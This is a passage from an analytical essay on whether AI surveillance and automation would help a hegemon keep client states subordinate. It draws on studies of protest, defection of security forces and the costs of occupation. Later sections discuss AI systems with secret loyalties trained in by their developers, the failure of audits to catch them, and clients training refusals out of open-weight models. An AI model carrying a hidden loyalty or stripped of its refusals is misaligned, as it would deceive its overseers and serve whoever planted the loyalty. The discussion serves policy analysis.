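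Denser surveillance might still deter protest. Martínez Pérez predicts in *Safe City, Silent Opposition* that a new surveillance system will at first lead people to hold small, spontaneous protests instead of mass gatherings, and will suppress all open opposition once it can follow everybody. The proposed test covers 180 Russian cities with varying exposure to the state's "Safe City" programme between 2011 and 2021, but the published summary gives no results. OVD-Info's *How Russian state uses cameras against protesters* reports that one supplier, NtechLab, was testing its recognition software in ten large cities by September 2020.

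The technology has also changed since these data were collected. In May 2026, The Decoder's *China turns its aging camera network into an AI-powered mass surveillance apparatus* summarized a Financial Times investigation that found local authorities were adding computer vision and language models to millions of old cameras. The authorities want to recognize suspicious behaviour and predict unrest, as well as identify people afterwards. AsiaNews' *Beijing is testing algorithms to 'prevent' social unrest* (2026) describes a patent from police in Fujian province for a system that combines sound sensors, cameras and official reports to detect "potential mass incidents" early. Patents and contracts are not evidence that such systems work, but the estimates from 2014 to 2020 probably understate what a well-equipped police force can do now.

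### Informers and algorithms

Secret police used to depend on informers, and digital surveillance may do some of the informers' work with less political backlash. Xu tested this in *The Unintrusive Nature of Digital Surveillance and Its Social Consequences* on 539 students at two Chinese universities in 2019. The students read about a university that had moved people into a worse dormitory and refused to refund the difference in rent. Some read that the university used student informers to find out who was protesting, some that it monitored the protesters online, and some that it did not know who was protesting.

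| Change compared with no surveillance | Informers | Digital surveillance |
|---|---|---|
| Expected share of students joining the protest (average 44%) | −18 percentage points | −16 percentage points |
| Trust in other students (0–10 scale) | −1.4 | −0.6 |
| Approval of the university (0–10 scale) | −1.4 | no significant change |

Digital surveillance reduced expected turnout about as much as informers did, but did less damage to trust and to the university's standing. It also made students less willing to join the protest, mainly because they expected fewer others to join, which is the mechanism in the threshold model.

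Xu's comparison of digital surveillance with informers is probably biased in favor of digital surveillance. The description of the informers mentioned betrayal and trading information for personal gain, which could lower trust in any setting. The protest was also hypothetical and took the form of an online complaint, which is naturally easier to monitor digitally. Xu found partial confirmation in a national survey that was under way when explosions in the port of Tianjin killed 173 people in August 2015. The government then sharply increased online surveillance and censorship. People interviewed afterwards felt less free to speak or petition the government, but trusted one another as much as before. The disaster itself may have affected some of these answers.

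The deterrent may also wear off. Chen and Zhan (2025), in *Does Digital Surveillance Boost Citizen Compliance?*, argue from Chinese evidence that surveillance encourages routine obedience at first, but less so as people get used to it and revise their estimates of the risk. If so, a government would have to keep punishing some people to keep others afraid.

In Guo's statistical analysis in *Under Watchful Eyes* (2024), cameras and neighbourhood agents in China both reduced protests, but only agents made it less likely that a complaint would escalate into unrest. The essay gives no estimates, so the size of the difference is unknown. Guo also interviewed agents, who visit people the police consider risky and settle complaints. Many start each month with ten points, which affect their pay. They lose one point for missing a required visit and between two and five for letting a complaint turn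 into collective action.

The agents succeed partly because they know what their neighbours want and fear, and can offer help as well as threats. A foreign power would find this much harder to copy than the cameras.

### Evidence from other dictatorships

Cross-country studies cover more kinds of government but use cruder measures. In *Digital Repression in Autocracies*, Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright (2020) built an index from experts' ratings of how much each dictatorship monitored, censored and shut down social media, filtered or shut down the internet, and set up platforms it controlled. In an average year between 2001 and 2017, a dictatorship had a 58% chance of at least one protest. After a one-point increase on the index, slightly more than a standard deviation, that chance was four to six percentage points lower the following year. The study compared each regime with itself over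 time, which removes fixed differences between regimes such as those in North Korea and Mozambique. But governments may have tightened several kinds of control at once. The index also leaves out facial recognition, and the experts may have rated some governments as more repressive because they knew that few people protested there.

Escaping subordination depends more on whether the government falls than on how many protests occur, and the evidence on government collapse is weaker. Regimes that scored one point higher on the digital repression index were 1.3 percentage points less likely to collapse in a given year, against a baseline of 3.7%. If this effect were causal, it would lower the chance of collapse over ten years from about 31% to 22%. But the result disappeared under some other statistical methods, and regimes that increased their own digital repression did not become noticeably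 less likely to collapse. They later committed more torture and political killing. Digital tools seem to have helped them choose their targets, which suggests that dictators use surveillance alongside violence rather than as a substitute for it.

Dragu and Lupu (2021), in *Digital Authoritarianism and the Future of Human Rights*, explain with a model why the effect on a government's survival could go either way. The government chooses an effort r to stop a movement from forming, and succeeds with probability S(r). The opposition chooses an effort p, and a movement that does form brings the government down with probability G(p). The government therefore falls with probability

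[1 − S(r)]G(p).

Better technology makes it easier for the government to prevent opposition and for the opposition to organize. The government always responds by doing more to prevent opposition, both because prevention is easier and because it expects more opposition. The opposition has conflicting incentives, since organizing is easier but more likely to be stopped. Movements become less likely to form, but the government's overall chance of falling can increase or decrease.

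A simple example shows the turning point. Let S(r) = r and G(p) = p, and let each side's cost be its effort squared divided by 2t, where t is the level of technology. When each side makes its best response to the other, r = t²/(1 + t²) and p = t/(1 + t²).

| Technology (t) | Movement stopped early | Movement wins if it forms | Government falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4% | 19% | 18% |
| 0.6 | 26% | 44% | 32% |
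| 1 | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| 2 | 80% | 40% | 8% |
| 4 | 94% | 24% | 1% |

In this example, technology at first helps the opposition and later helps the government. Across the last three rows, someone who looked only at movements that had formed would see their success rate fall from 50% to 24%, while the risk to the government fell from 25% to 1%. The percentages come from assumed costs, and nobody knows where real countries would fall in the table, but the model gives a reason to take the undercount of failed movements seriously. In the model, if technology lowers only the government's costs, the government always becomes less likely to fall. A hegemon could come close to creating these conditions by supplying surveillance to its client while keeping protesters off secure messaging services.

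### Governments that fell anyway

Mass protests have continued in the 2020s, and some have brought down governments that had considerable surveillance powers. The table compares three such uprisings with two that failed to remove a government.

| Protests | Surveillance and digital control | Security forces | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh, 2024 | A national centre for intercepting calls and internet traffic; internet shutdowns | Police and paramilitaries shot protesters; the army finally declined to enforce a curfew by force | Prime minister fled |
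| Nepal, 2025 | Police cameras in Kathmandu; a ban on most large social media platforms | Police shot protesters; the army did not save the government | Prime minister resigned |
| Madagascar, 2025 | Spyware for individual phones | Security forces fired on crowds; an elite army unit joined the protesters | President fled and the army took power |
| Kenya, 2024–25 | Chinese-built camera network in Nairobi; phone tracking | Police shot protesters and were accused of abducting activists; no major unit defected | President withdrew a tax bill and stayed |
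| Iran, 2025–26 | Facial recognition, phone monitoring and internet shutdowns | Forces killed thousands and stayed loyal | Government survived the protests |

The three governments that fell had all repressed the protests. *Who inherits the Gen Z uprisings?* (Dhar 2026) gives estimates of 1,400 deaths in Bangladesh and at least 77 in Nepal. Digital repression helped start the revolt in Nepal, where a social media ban brought furious young people onto the streets and the prime minister was out of office within two days. *Protest and Change in an Undemocratic Moment* (Thaler 2026) recounts that Nepalis then used a poll on the chat service Discord to help choose an interim leader.

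The protesters' loose organization probably made surveillance less useful. Chenoweth and Cebul (2026), in *Why Gen-Z Is Rising*, describe the recent youth movements as often decentralized and leaderless. Arresting a few organizers does little to stop a crowd that gathers around a shared grievance. Concessions may also affect whether leaders stay in power. Qayyum (2026), in *Four factors explain why Gen Z toppled rulers*, observes that leaders in Sri Lanka, Bangladesh and Nepal could each have conceded something small but chose to clear the streets. Kenya's president, by contrast, gave up the tax bill and stayed in office.

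These uprisings show that ordinary digital surveillance does not make a government safe. They are weaker evidence that systems like China's would also fail to, because none of the three fallen governments could identify people across a whole country by face, phone and official record. Iran came closer, but its surveillance did not stop huge crowds from forming either. Its government survived because its forces were willing to shoot and did not defect in large numbers. Thaler cites Iran as an example of how hard it is to force change on an entrenched regime.

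None of the five cases directly tests a hegemon's control. Bangladesh's prime minister, Sheikh Hasina, had close ties to India and fled there, but India neither ran her government nor sent troops to save it. The table also omits any protests that surveillance prevented. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's *Global Protest Tracker* counted more than 107 significant antigovernment protests worldwide in the year to September 2026, including more than 17 in countries classed as not free. Protest is still possible under dictatorship, but these figures cannot show how much there would have been without surveillance.

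### When the watcher is foreign

The Chinese results should carry over best to a client government that has its own police, population records and neighbourhood informers. Such a government can buy the equipment. Beraja and colleagues found that winning a police contract after a period of unrest roughly tripled a Chinese firm's chance of starting to export. But the client would also need the data and trained staff. One Chinese contract specified a facial-recognition system covering at least 30 million people, and such a system is of little use without reliable photographs and names. Police departments that bought AI also hired fewer officers and gave a larger share of the new recruits desk jobs.

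A hegemon that watches the population directly may lack local informants and not speak the language, and it cannot count on the public support for surveillance that China's government has. Guo found that messages presenting cameras as a way to care for children and old people raised support by nearly one point on a seven-point scale. A foreign power would struggle to make that argument, but it might not need to if it does not care about local opinion.

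The West Bank, which Israel has occupied since 1967, is probably the best-documented example. Israeli soldiers have used a phone app called Blue Wolf to photograph Palestinians and match them to a military database, and a related system called Red Wolf scans faces at checkpoints in Hebron. Israeli intelligence also intercepts Palestinian phone calls in bulk and has trained a language model on intercepted Arabic. Israel has enough informants because it controls permits to work, travel and get medical treatment, and can trade them for information. A foreign power can therefore overcome some of its disadvantages if it controls enough of daily life.

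Palestinian protest has not driven Israel out, either before or since the introduction of facial recognition. Armed resistance grew as these systems spread. New armed groups emerged in Jenin and Nablus in 2021 and 2022 and recruited openly on social media. Israel watched Gaza closely from outside but did not respond adequately as Hamas prepared the attack of October 2023. Israeli intelligence had obtained a version of the plan more than a year earlier, but senior officers doubted that Hamas could carry it out, a mistake that more data alone would not have corrected.

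*From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compared six AI systems, including Lavender, which Israel has used to flag suspected militants in Gaza, and China's Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which flags people in Xinjiang for investigation. The features that enabled abuse included data identifying members of vulnerable groups and human reviewers who did not do their job. Israeli intelligence officers told journalists in 2024 that they had relied on Lavender while believing that about one in ten of its identifications was wrong. The army disputed their account of how it used the system. If the officers were right, a foreign power may act on a system's identifications despite a high rate of false alarms.

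In Russian-held Ukraine, large protests stopped before Russia had built much of a digital surveillance system. Thousands of people demonstrated in Kherson, Melitopol and other towns in March 2022. Russian troops dispersed them with tear gas, stun grenades and gunfire, and abducted local officials and activists. The large protests ended within weeks. Russia then rerouted internet traffic through its own networks and expanded "filtration", in which officers photograph and fingerprint people, question them and search their phones. Residents resisted in secret, passing the positions of Russian troops to the Ukrainian army, which forced the Russians to withdraw from Kherson in November 2022.

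Nobody appears to have measured how much surveillance reduced protest in either territory, and neither is a perfect model of subordination. Most Russian officers could read what the people they stopped had written, and Israel has many Arabic speakers, so the cases are weak evidence about a hegemon that cannot understand the population's language. Russia and Israel also had soldiers nearby to act on what their systems found. A hegemon without a garrison would have to send its list of suspects to the client government's police, who might warn their neighbours instead of arresting them.

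## Whether machines would end the defection of security forces

Even a government that can identify its opponents needs people to arrest them. Those people have interests of their own, and the ruler cannot fully observe their effort, which economists call an agency problem. The problem is worse with soldiers and police than with tax clerks, because soldiers and police are armed. They can refuse an order, stand aside while a crowd wins, or take power themselves.

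Senior Tunisian commanders reportedly refused in January 2011 to use indiscriminate violence against protesters. As openDemocracy's *Changing sides doesn't always make for transformation* points out, they neither joined the demonstrators nor forced the president to leave, but he fled anyway. In the Philippines in 1986, senior commanders went further and broke with Ferdinand Marcos, whom Washington had supported for two decades. That defection led to something close to an exit from subordination. The Philippine Senate rejected a new treaty for the American military bases in 1991, and the last American forces left in 1992.

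### The arrests that never happened

East Germany in October 1989 is an often-cited example of secret police disobeying orders. Dragu and Gieczewski (2024) write in *Strength in Numbers* that on 8 October Honecker and the Stasi's chief, Erich Mielke, ordered mass arrests under a state-of-emergency plan, and that local Stasi offices ignored the order.

The surviving order looks weaker than that. According to Stasi Mediathek's *Anweisung Mielkes zur konsequenten Zurückdrängung aller gegen das DDR-Regime gerichteten Handlungen*, Mielke put all staff on full alert and told district offices to be ready to break up gatherings and, "if necessary", to arrest known suspects at short notice. A history published by the Bundesarchiv, Germany's federal archive, also describes an instruction to update the arrest lists. The local offices may have disobeyed less than the story suggests, because the final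 order to make the arrests seems never to have come.

The same history explains why the leadership hesitated. On the day of the order, two senior party officials, Egon Krenz and Günter Schabowski, began preparing to force Honecker to change course, and they soon told Mielke about the plan. That morning Mielke had still demanded that the police break up every demonstration, but by the afternoon he did not object to a negotiated end to the clashes in Dresden, where days of street fighting had demoralized the security forces.

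In Leipzig the next day, the party, police and Stasi had intended to crush the march. But 70,000 people came, and local leaders did not want to risk it without explicit backing from Berlin. Runde Ecke Leipzig's *October 9, 1989*, a page by the museum in the Stasi's former Leipzig headquarters, reports that the police chief suggested retreating. Honecker could not be reached by telephone, so the acting party secretary cancelled the operation on his own authority. The National Security Archive adds that the Soviet Union had advised East Germany not to use force.

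Machines would have solved only part of Honecker's problem. Demoralized policemen would have mattered less, and he might not have needed Leipzig's cooperation. But machines would not have ended the split in the leadership or changed Moscow's advice. Much would also have depended on what they did when no instructions came from Berlin. They would have stood still if they needed permission to act, and attacked if they had standing orders to clear the streets.

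### What a security budget buys

Dragu and Gieczewski use a simple model to show why a large security force may protect a ruler badly. The ruler gives a security chief a budget B. The chief spends S of it on security and pockets the rest. The regime survives with probability αS, where α is the competence of the force. If the regime falls, the chief loses a fraction γ of the stolen money. The chief therefore chooses S to maximize

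(B − S)(1 − γ + γαS),

and the best choice is

S = B/2 − (1 − γ)/(2αγ),

or nothing at all if this is negative. Suppose the budget is 0.6 and the force is fully competent (α = 1):

| Share of the stolen money the chief loses if the regime falls | Spent on security | Chance the regime survives |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.30 | 30% |
| 80% | 0.18 | 18% |
| 70% | 0.09 | 9% |
| 60% | 0 | 0% |

Even a chief who would lose everything in a collapse steals half the budget, because otherwise they would have nothing to protect. A chief who can keep 40% of the money after a collapse spends nothing on preventing one. A hegemon can unintentionally make this worse by giving its client's generals visas, foreign bank accounts and a likely seat on an evacuation flight, so that they have less to lose when the client government falls.

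Because machines do not steal, a regime that used them could put its whole budget of 0.6 into security. Its chance of survival would then be 60%, twice what the most dependent human chief provides. But officials have to buy the machines and contractors have to service them, so some of the theft would shift to them. Dragu and Gieczewski's other example is the Russian army of 2022. They think corruption is why it did much worse than experts expected, even though it started with better equipment than Ukraine's.

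### Armies strong enough to overthrow a ruler

A force strong enough to protect a ruler is also strong enough to remove that ruler, while a force too weak to stage a coup may be too weak to stop a rebellion. Political scientists call this the guardianship dilemma. *The Guardianship Dilemma* (McMahon and Slantchev 2015) argues that a powerful enemy of the state makes a coup less attractive, because officers who overthrow the government then have to defeat that enemy themselves.

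The main threat to plotters in a subordinate state may be the hegemon. During the Hungarian uprising of 1956, the client government lost control of the country after many Hungarian soldiers stood aside or joined the rebels. Their defection did not stop Soviet forces, which then arrested the new defence minister during negotiations and crushed the uprising.

*Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma* (Paine 2022) focuses on armies that decline to fight a popular uprising, rather than on coups. A competent army often survives a change of regime intact, so it has little reason to take risks for the old ruler. It stays loyal mainly when the opposition is radical enough to threaten the whole elite, including officers. Egypt's army fits the argument well. It let President Hosni Mubarak fall in 2011 and kept its businesses, budget and American aid.

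Iran's generals made the same choice in 1979 and were wrong about the opposition, which executed many of them within months. Literary Hub's *Considering the Lessons of the Cold War*, an extract from a book by the political scientist Adam Casey, describes how the revolutionary government then built the Revolutionary Guards and the Basij militia and set up an organization to monitor the regular army's loyalty. These precautions may help explain why Iran's forces did not defect in large numbers in 2025–26.

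A machine has no career to protect after a revolution, so it would not stand aside for Paine's reason, but its commander might. An arsenal of drones would probably survive a change of regime even better than an army does, because the new government could use the drones as soon as somebody handed over the access codes. A commander who controlled them could therefore offer the winning side something very valuable.

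### When the hegemon's own army defects

Portugal's African colonies became independent after a defection in Lisbon. Portugal had been fighting independence movements in Angola, Mozambique and Guinea-Bissau since 1961. As Skórzyński (2025) recounts, younger officers first rebelled over their own treatment and only later set out to end the wars. One grievance was that new rules let officers from outside the career army overtake them in promotion. They also came to believe that Portugal could not win. They formed the Captains' Movement in September 1973 and began preparing a coup because the government was determined to keep fighting.

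Junior officers took power in Portugal on 25 April 1974. Defense.info's *Looking Back at the Portuguese Revolution on its 50th Anniversary* (2024) describes ending the colonial wars as their major objective, because they were tired of endless deployments. All five of Portugal's African colonies were independent by the end of 1975.

Automation would directly threaten this form of defection. If Portugal had fought with machines, it would have sent fewer captains to Africa for fewer tours, and the grievances that led to the coup might never have built up. AI surveillance might also have exposed the movement, which spent seven months recruiting officers. However, the government fell even though it had warning. On 16 March 1974 an infantry regiment set out for Lisbon in a premature rising, and the authorities stopped it and arrested many of those involved. The main coup succeeded less than six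 weeks later.

### How patrons kept client armies loyal

The best evidence on defection in subordinate states comes from the Cold War. In *The Durability of Client Regimes* (2020), Casey compiled data on every autocratic client regime between 1946 and 2010. Support from the United States, France or Britain was not associated with a regime's survival, while Soviet support reduced the risk of collapse. Casey attributes the difference to coups, because Moscow imposed effective methods to prevent them on its clients and the Western powers left theirs vulnerable.

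Casey explained the mechanism in the Democracy Paradox interview *Adam Casey on How Military Aid Can Stabilize and Destabilize Foreign Autocrats*. Each patron built armies like its own. The Americans wanted a professional army that stayed out of politics, but in a fragile dictatorship such an army became a powerful rival to the ruler. The Soviet model placed a political commissar and a member of the secret police alongside each commander. In the system's early years, the commissar had to countersign the commander's orders. The secret police member looked for disloyalty. The ruling party also recruited heavily among the officers. Casey found that no army ever ousted a Soviet-backed regime.

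South Vietnam shows how the American approach failed. President Ngô Đình Diệm gave military commands to political allies, built a rival paramilitary force and set up overlapping intelligence agencies. His American advisers thought this irrational because it weakened the army. In November 1960, paratroopers trained by the Americans nearly overthrew him, and the paramilitaries held them off until loyal units arrived. Three years later another coup succeeded, this time with American support.

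These results exaggerate how much the Soviet methods themselves achieved. Several Soviet clients, including Cuba and Angola, had governments that came to power through their own revolutions and built their own armies, which would have made them durable anyway. Soviet troops stationed in much of Eastern Europe would also have deterred plotters there. According to Levitsky and Way (2022), Angola and Mozambique were the only Soviet clients in sub-Saharan Africa to outlive the Cold War, and both had revolutionary origins.

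Coups are also a poor measure of exits from subordination. Casey observes that many coups in American clients replaced one pro-American junta with another, so Washington could tolerate much disloyalty to client rulers without losing control of their countries. Moscow had nearly eliminated coups among its clients, but still lost Eastern Europe once crowds filled the streets and it decided not to send its own troops.

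AI could make the Soviet method easier to copy. Officers hate having a junior commissar countersign their orders, and trying to impose such controls can provoke the coup they are supposed to prevent. Casey's example is Ghana, where the army overthrew Kwame Nkrumah in 1966. Software that reads officers' messages and tracks their meetings does some of the secret police's work without stationing anyone in the barracks. It might also cause less resentment. In Xu's experiment with Chinese students, digital surveillance damaged trust less than informers did, although armed officers may react differently from students.

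This use of AI requires no robot soldiers, so it is likely to affect defection first. It should work much better against coups than against armies that stand aside, because plotters have to talk to one another in advance and surveillance can catch them doing so. Security forces can decide to stand aside without such planning. The Leipzig police chief who suggested a retreat apparently made up his mind on the day, when he saw the crowd.

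### Foreign soldiers as reliable force

Rulers have long looked for security forces who would not sympathize with protesters. Bahrain's Sunni monarchy governs a mostly Shia population and has kept Shia citizens largely out of its army and police, filling many of the positions with Sunni recruits from countries such as Pakistan, Jordan, Syria and Yemen. When mass protests broke out in February 2011, these recruits had few relatives among the demonstrators, and many owed their jobs and right of residence to the monarchy.

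In March about 1,000 Saudi soldiers and 500 police from the United Arab Emirates crossed into Bahrain. They mainly guarded important sites, which left Bahrain's own forces free to clear the protesters' camp in the capital two days later. No major unit defected.

Bahrain's experience suggests that a small, rich client government with a neighbour willing to help can keep its security forces from defecting without AI, at least for a time. Machines would give a similar option to governments with larger populations and fewer allies. They would also avoid a major grievance of Bahrain's opposition, which resented the jobs and citizenship given to foreign recruits. Foreign recruits also have to be paid and can go home. Saudi Arabia gained influence over Bahrain by rescuing its government, and a country that a client depends on for its machines may gain similar influence.

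### Replacing the people a ruler needs

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) starts from rulers' dependence on soldiers, officials and workers, as Kulveit and colleagues do. It treats people's reluctance to follow unethical or illegal orders as a crucial check on power. It argues that sufficiently advanced AI would remove this check, because a leader could replace those people with systems that obey one person. The leader could then replace the allies who had helped with the takeover.

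They describe three dangers:

- AI systems in the army or government might be openly loyal to one leader, perhaps because the leader insisted on it during a crisis.
- They might have secret loyalties that developers or officials had trained into them.
- A few people might have exclusive access to AI that is superhuman at weapons design, strategy or hacking.

A coup of this kind would not require a fully automated army. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar point out that coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep everyone else from intervening. By the same reasoning, a few automated units around the palace might be enough for a ruler to defeat a coup, though they would be much less useful against an uprising in forty towns.

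The argument mainly concerns someone seizing power in their own country, and it assumes AI that surpasses top human experts and robots that can fully replace soldiers. Parts of it also apply to subordinate states, since a client government that no longer needed its soldiers' consent would be harder for its people to remove. But an AI-enabled coup would itself be a defection, and a general who gained control of a client's machines could use them to break with the hegemon. The technology could therefore prevent defection by large numbers of discontented junior officers while making it possible for a single well-placed official.

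### What would have to be automated

The people who carry out repression can defect at any of its several steps. By late 2026 machines had taken over some of these steps, but no government could put down a national uprising without large numbers of people.

| Step | How people can defect | Automation by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Identification | Analysts leave names off a list | Software does much of the work |
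| Decision | Officers delay or cancel an operation | Software recommends; people usually authorize force |
| Force | Soldiers refuse to shoot or join the crowd | Armed drones common in war; no substitute for riot police |
| Maintenance | Mechanics sabotage equipment | People do nearly all of it |
| Supply | Drivers and railway workers stop deliveries | Robots carry some supplies near the front |
| Command | Generals change sides | People are in charge |

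Identification is the most automated part of enforcement, as the systems in China and the West Bank show. Decisions are harder to automate well because the software learns from officials' records. *The Stasi and the East German Revolution of 1989* (2010) found that the Stasi gave the party a distorted picture of society. Even during the revolution, the Stasi believed that a vigorous presentation of party policy could cure popular discontent. A system trained on its reports would probably have recommended more propaganda.

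Some sanctions no longer require anyone to confront the target. In June 2022, people travelling to the Chinese city of Zhengzhou to protest about frozen bank deposits found that their Covid health codes had turned red, which barred them from trains and public places. A few officials had done what would otherwise have taken many policemen at roadblocks. But this only delayed the confrontation. The city punished the officials after an outcry, and when hundreds of depositors managed to protest there in July, the authorities still relied on men in plain clothes, who beat the protesters and dragged them away.

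Machines have replaced people more in fighting wars than in using force against crowds. In the war in Ukraine, drones came to cause most casualties. People flew most of these drones, though on some models software guided the final approach after the pilot chose a target. In July 2025 a Ukrainian brigade reported capturing a Russian position and taking prisoners using only drones and ground robots. Both armies still needed hundreds of thousands of soldiers, many of them to hold ground.

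A drone can kill a protester, but it cannot search a flat, carry someone to a van or guard a prison, which are all part of controlling a city without destroying it. Police in several Chinese cities have used patrol robots, mostly as mobile cameras and loudspeakers. In 2022 the Israeli army installed a remotely operated turret above a checkpoint in Hebron that could fire tear gas, stun grenades and sponge-tipped bullets. The turret is the closest existing example of a foreign power automating crowd control, but it still has an operator, who can refuse to fire. A government willing to kill on a large scale would have less need for searches, arrests and prisons, so automation may help the most brutal rulers first.

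Maintenance and supply may be the last parts of enforcement to be automated. Afghanistan's air force depended on foreign contractors, and many of its aircraft became unusable after the contractors left in the summer of 2021. In Belarus, railway workers wrecked signalling equipment in early 2022 to slow the trains supplying Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and hackers attacked the railway's computers. The sabotage caused some delays, but the authorities arrested dozens of people and the trains kept running.

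### Who commands the machines

A subordinate state's own government and the government that dominates it both have an interest in controlling the machines, and each has reason to fear the other. The British faced an older form of this problem in India. After much of their Indian army rebelled in 1857, they raised the proportion of British soldiers and kept nearly all the artillery in British hands. Indian soldiers could still keep order, but they would have found another rebellion much harder to win.

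If the hegemon commands the machines, the client government loses its own power to defect. Sadat could expel Soviet advisers in 1972 because Egypt's army obeyed him. He could hardly have done so if Moscow had controlled the army's weapons and most of the police in Cairo. This control would also make the hegemon visibly responsible for every death. It would have to understand local politics well enough to give sensible orders, which is work that client governments largely exist to do for it.

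If the client commands the machines, it no longer has to fear its own army, and the hegemon loses a way of disciplining it. Washington could support Diệm's removal in 1963 because South Vietnamese generals were willing to carry it out. If machines that obeyed only the president guarded a client government, the hegemon would have no generals to support in a coup. In a serious quarrel, the president could also use the machines to attack the hegemon's bases.

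A hegemon would therefore probably prefer divided control, in which the client gives routine orders but certain actions require the hegemon's approval. This resembles the Soviet rule that a commissar had to countersign an officer's orders, except that a machine would not act without the second signature. Such a veto could prevent an attack on the hegemon's troops, but it could not make an unwilling client govern as the hegemon wished.

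A hegemon would find it easier to build secret loyalties into the machines it exports than to demand an open veto over their use. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar think that auditors may fail to detect a hidden loyalty if the auditors' AI is weaker than the developer's. They mostly worry about executives at AI companies, but the gap in AI capability between a hegemon and a poor client could easily be larger than the gap between a company and its government. A client would have to assume that its imported machines might obey the hegemon in a crisis, so it might keep some human soldiers, who could still defect.

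### The people who remain

One objection to the idea that machines would end defection is that operators, engineers and commanders would remain. If n people each refuse independently with probability r, the chance that all of them obey is (1 − r)ⁿ, which falls as n grows.

| People who all have to obey | Each refuses with probability 5% | Each refuses with probability 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.6% | 37% |
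| 20 | 36% | 82% |
| 5 | 77% | 95% |

A ruler who needs five people is much safer than one who needs a hundred, and can pay the five well, watch them closely and choose them for loyalty. The five can also work far from the crowd, or in the hegemon's territory, where they would not recognize anyone on their screens.

The comparison slightly overstates the machines' advantage, because an ordinary army does not need every soldier to obey. It can lose a few hundred men to refusals and still clear a square. Its main weakness is that refusals spread, since a soldier who sees others lower their rifles is more likely to do the same. A small crew running an automated force is less exposed to this, but a single person with special access is a greater threat. The engineer who maintains the command software has more power than any private in a conventional army, and perhaps more than most generals. The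 ruler will know this and may give several people overlapping controls, but then more people have to obey.

### Machines that fail or change hands

Machines can also break down, and enemies can jam, capture or hack them. Both sides in Ukraine lost large numbers of drones to electronic jamming and responded with drones that trailed fibre-optic cables and with software that could finish an attack without a radio link. Each remedy took time and created new weaknesses. A protest movement has nothing like the Ukrainian army's electronic warfare units, so it could disrupt machines this way only with help from a rival power or from insiders.

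Hacking is potentially more serious, because it can turn the machines against their owner. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar warn that a group with a large lead in cyber capabilities could attack many military systems at once, disabling some and taking over others. Thousands of drones that run the same software share the same flaws, so an automated army could conceivably be taken over in an afternoon, while human armies rarely change sides that quickly.

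In a subordinate state, the domestic opposition is probably too weak to exploit this danger, while the hegemon that supplied the software is best placed to do so. The government might therefore be better protected from its own people but more vulnerable to the hegemon.

### Machines that refuse

The last objection is that AI systems might refuse unlawful orders, as some soldiers do. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want developers to build systems that obey the law and will not help with coups, even when a leader insists that an order is legal. But they note that existing military AI follows instructions and leaves its human operators to judge whether those instructions are legal. Armies may be reluctant to buy weapons that can refuse orders, and a leader could use AI to write justifications that a cautious system would accept.

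Machines that obey the law would restrain a client government only if the law itself restrained it. Bahrain's king declared a state of emergency the day before his forces cleared the protest camp in 2011, so a machine trained to check for legal authority would have found it in that declaration. To refuse, as the Tunisian commanders reportedly did, the machine would need a rule against shooting unarmed people that no local decree could override.

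A supplier could train such a rule into its systems, and some hegemons might want it, since a massacre by a client can embarrass its patron. A client that disliked the rule could look for a less scrupulous supplier or try to train the refusals out of an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download and modify. If neither worked, the supplier would decide which orders the machines refused, and these could include an order to expel the hegemon's troops.

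## Whether automation would lower the hegemon's cost of control

A hegemon may let a state go even when its troops are loyal and the population is quiet, because holding on costs more than it brings in. In the simplest version of this decision, the hegemon keeps control as long as

B − C > R,

where B is the yearly benefit of control, C is its yearly cost, and R is what the hegemon would gain each year from ordinary dealings with the same state if it were independent, such as trade or a rented base. Suppose B is 10, R is 6 and C is 5. Control brings in 5 after costs, which is less than 6, so it pays to let go. If automation halves the cost to 2.5, control brings in 7.5 and is worth keeping. The cost doesn't even have to halve, because any figure below 4 would reverse the decision.

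In *Democracy and Robots*, the political scientist Gartzke similarly describes a state that can make, buy or take what it wants, and that prefers to take it when doing so requires few resources.

Real hegemons rarely give up control as soon as it costs more than it brings in, partly because the people who benefit from it are often not the ones who pay for it. France fought for almost eight years to keep Algeria, where about a million European settlers had strong allies in the army and parliament. It changed course only after the war had brought down the Fourth Republic. A hegemon may also fear that releasing one state will encourage others to break away. A state can therefore stay subordinate for years after control has become a net loss, and automation could lengthen the delay by making the loss smaller and easier to ignore.

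### What the bill consists of

The table splits the cost of 5 in the example into six parts. The numbers are invented, as are the savings.

| Part of the cost | Without AI | AI does analysis and paperwork | Machines also do most patrols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Troops and police | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Administration and surveillance | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Casualties | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Domestic opposition | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
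| Foreign sanctions | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Damage to the controlled economy | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| **Total cost** | **5.0** | **4.2** | **2.2** |
| Benefit of 10 minus cost | 5.0 | 5.8 | 7.8 |
| Better choice if independence is worth 6 | Let go | Let go | Keep control |

AI already does analysis and paperwork well, but they are too small a share of the cost of control to change the hegemon's decision. Foreign administrators have often been a minor expense. About a thousand officers of the Indian Civil Service could govern some 300 million people for Britain because Indians on much lower pay did nearly all the work below them.

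Replacing soldiers with machines would save more, because it would reduce the wage bill, deaths and opposition at home. Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024) argue in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* that autonomous weapons make it politically easier to attack a much weaker state, since fewer of the attacker's own people die. This doesn't require superhuman AI, and they expect it even if the weapons kill no more civilians than human soldiers would. With fewer people on the battlefield, journalists and civilian overseers would also find it harder to learn what happened there.

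AI would do little to protect a hegemon from foreign sanctions. In December 1948 Dutch troops captured the capital of the Indonesian republic and most of its leaders. The United States suspended part of its Marshall Plan aid to the Netherlands and threatened to stop the rest, and the Dutch transferred sovereignty a year later. Guerrilla attacks had also worn the Dutch down, but their government would have been just as exposed to American pressure if its army had been made up of machines.

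Automation would also leave most of the damage to the subordinate society's economy in place. Software can shorten the wait at a checkpoint, but curfews still stop trade and skilled people still emigrate.

### How many soldiers an occupation takes

The best-known staffing rule for occupations and counterinsurgency is 20 security personnel per 1,000 inhabitants. A country of 10 million would need 200,000.

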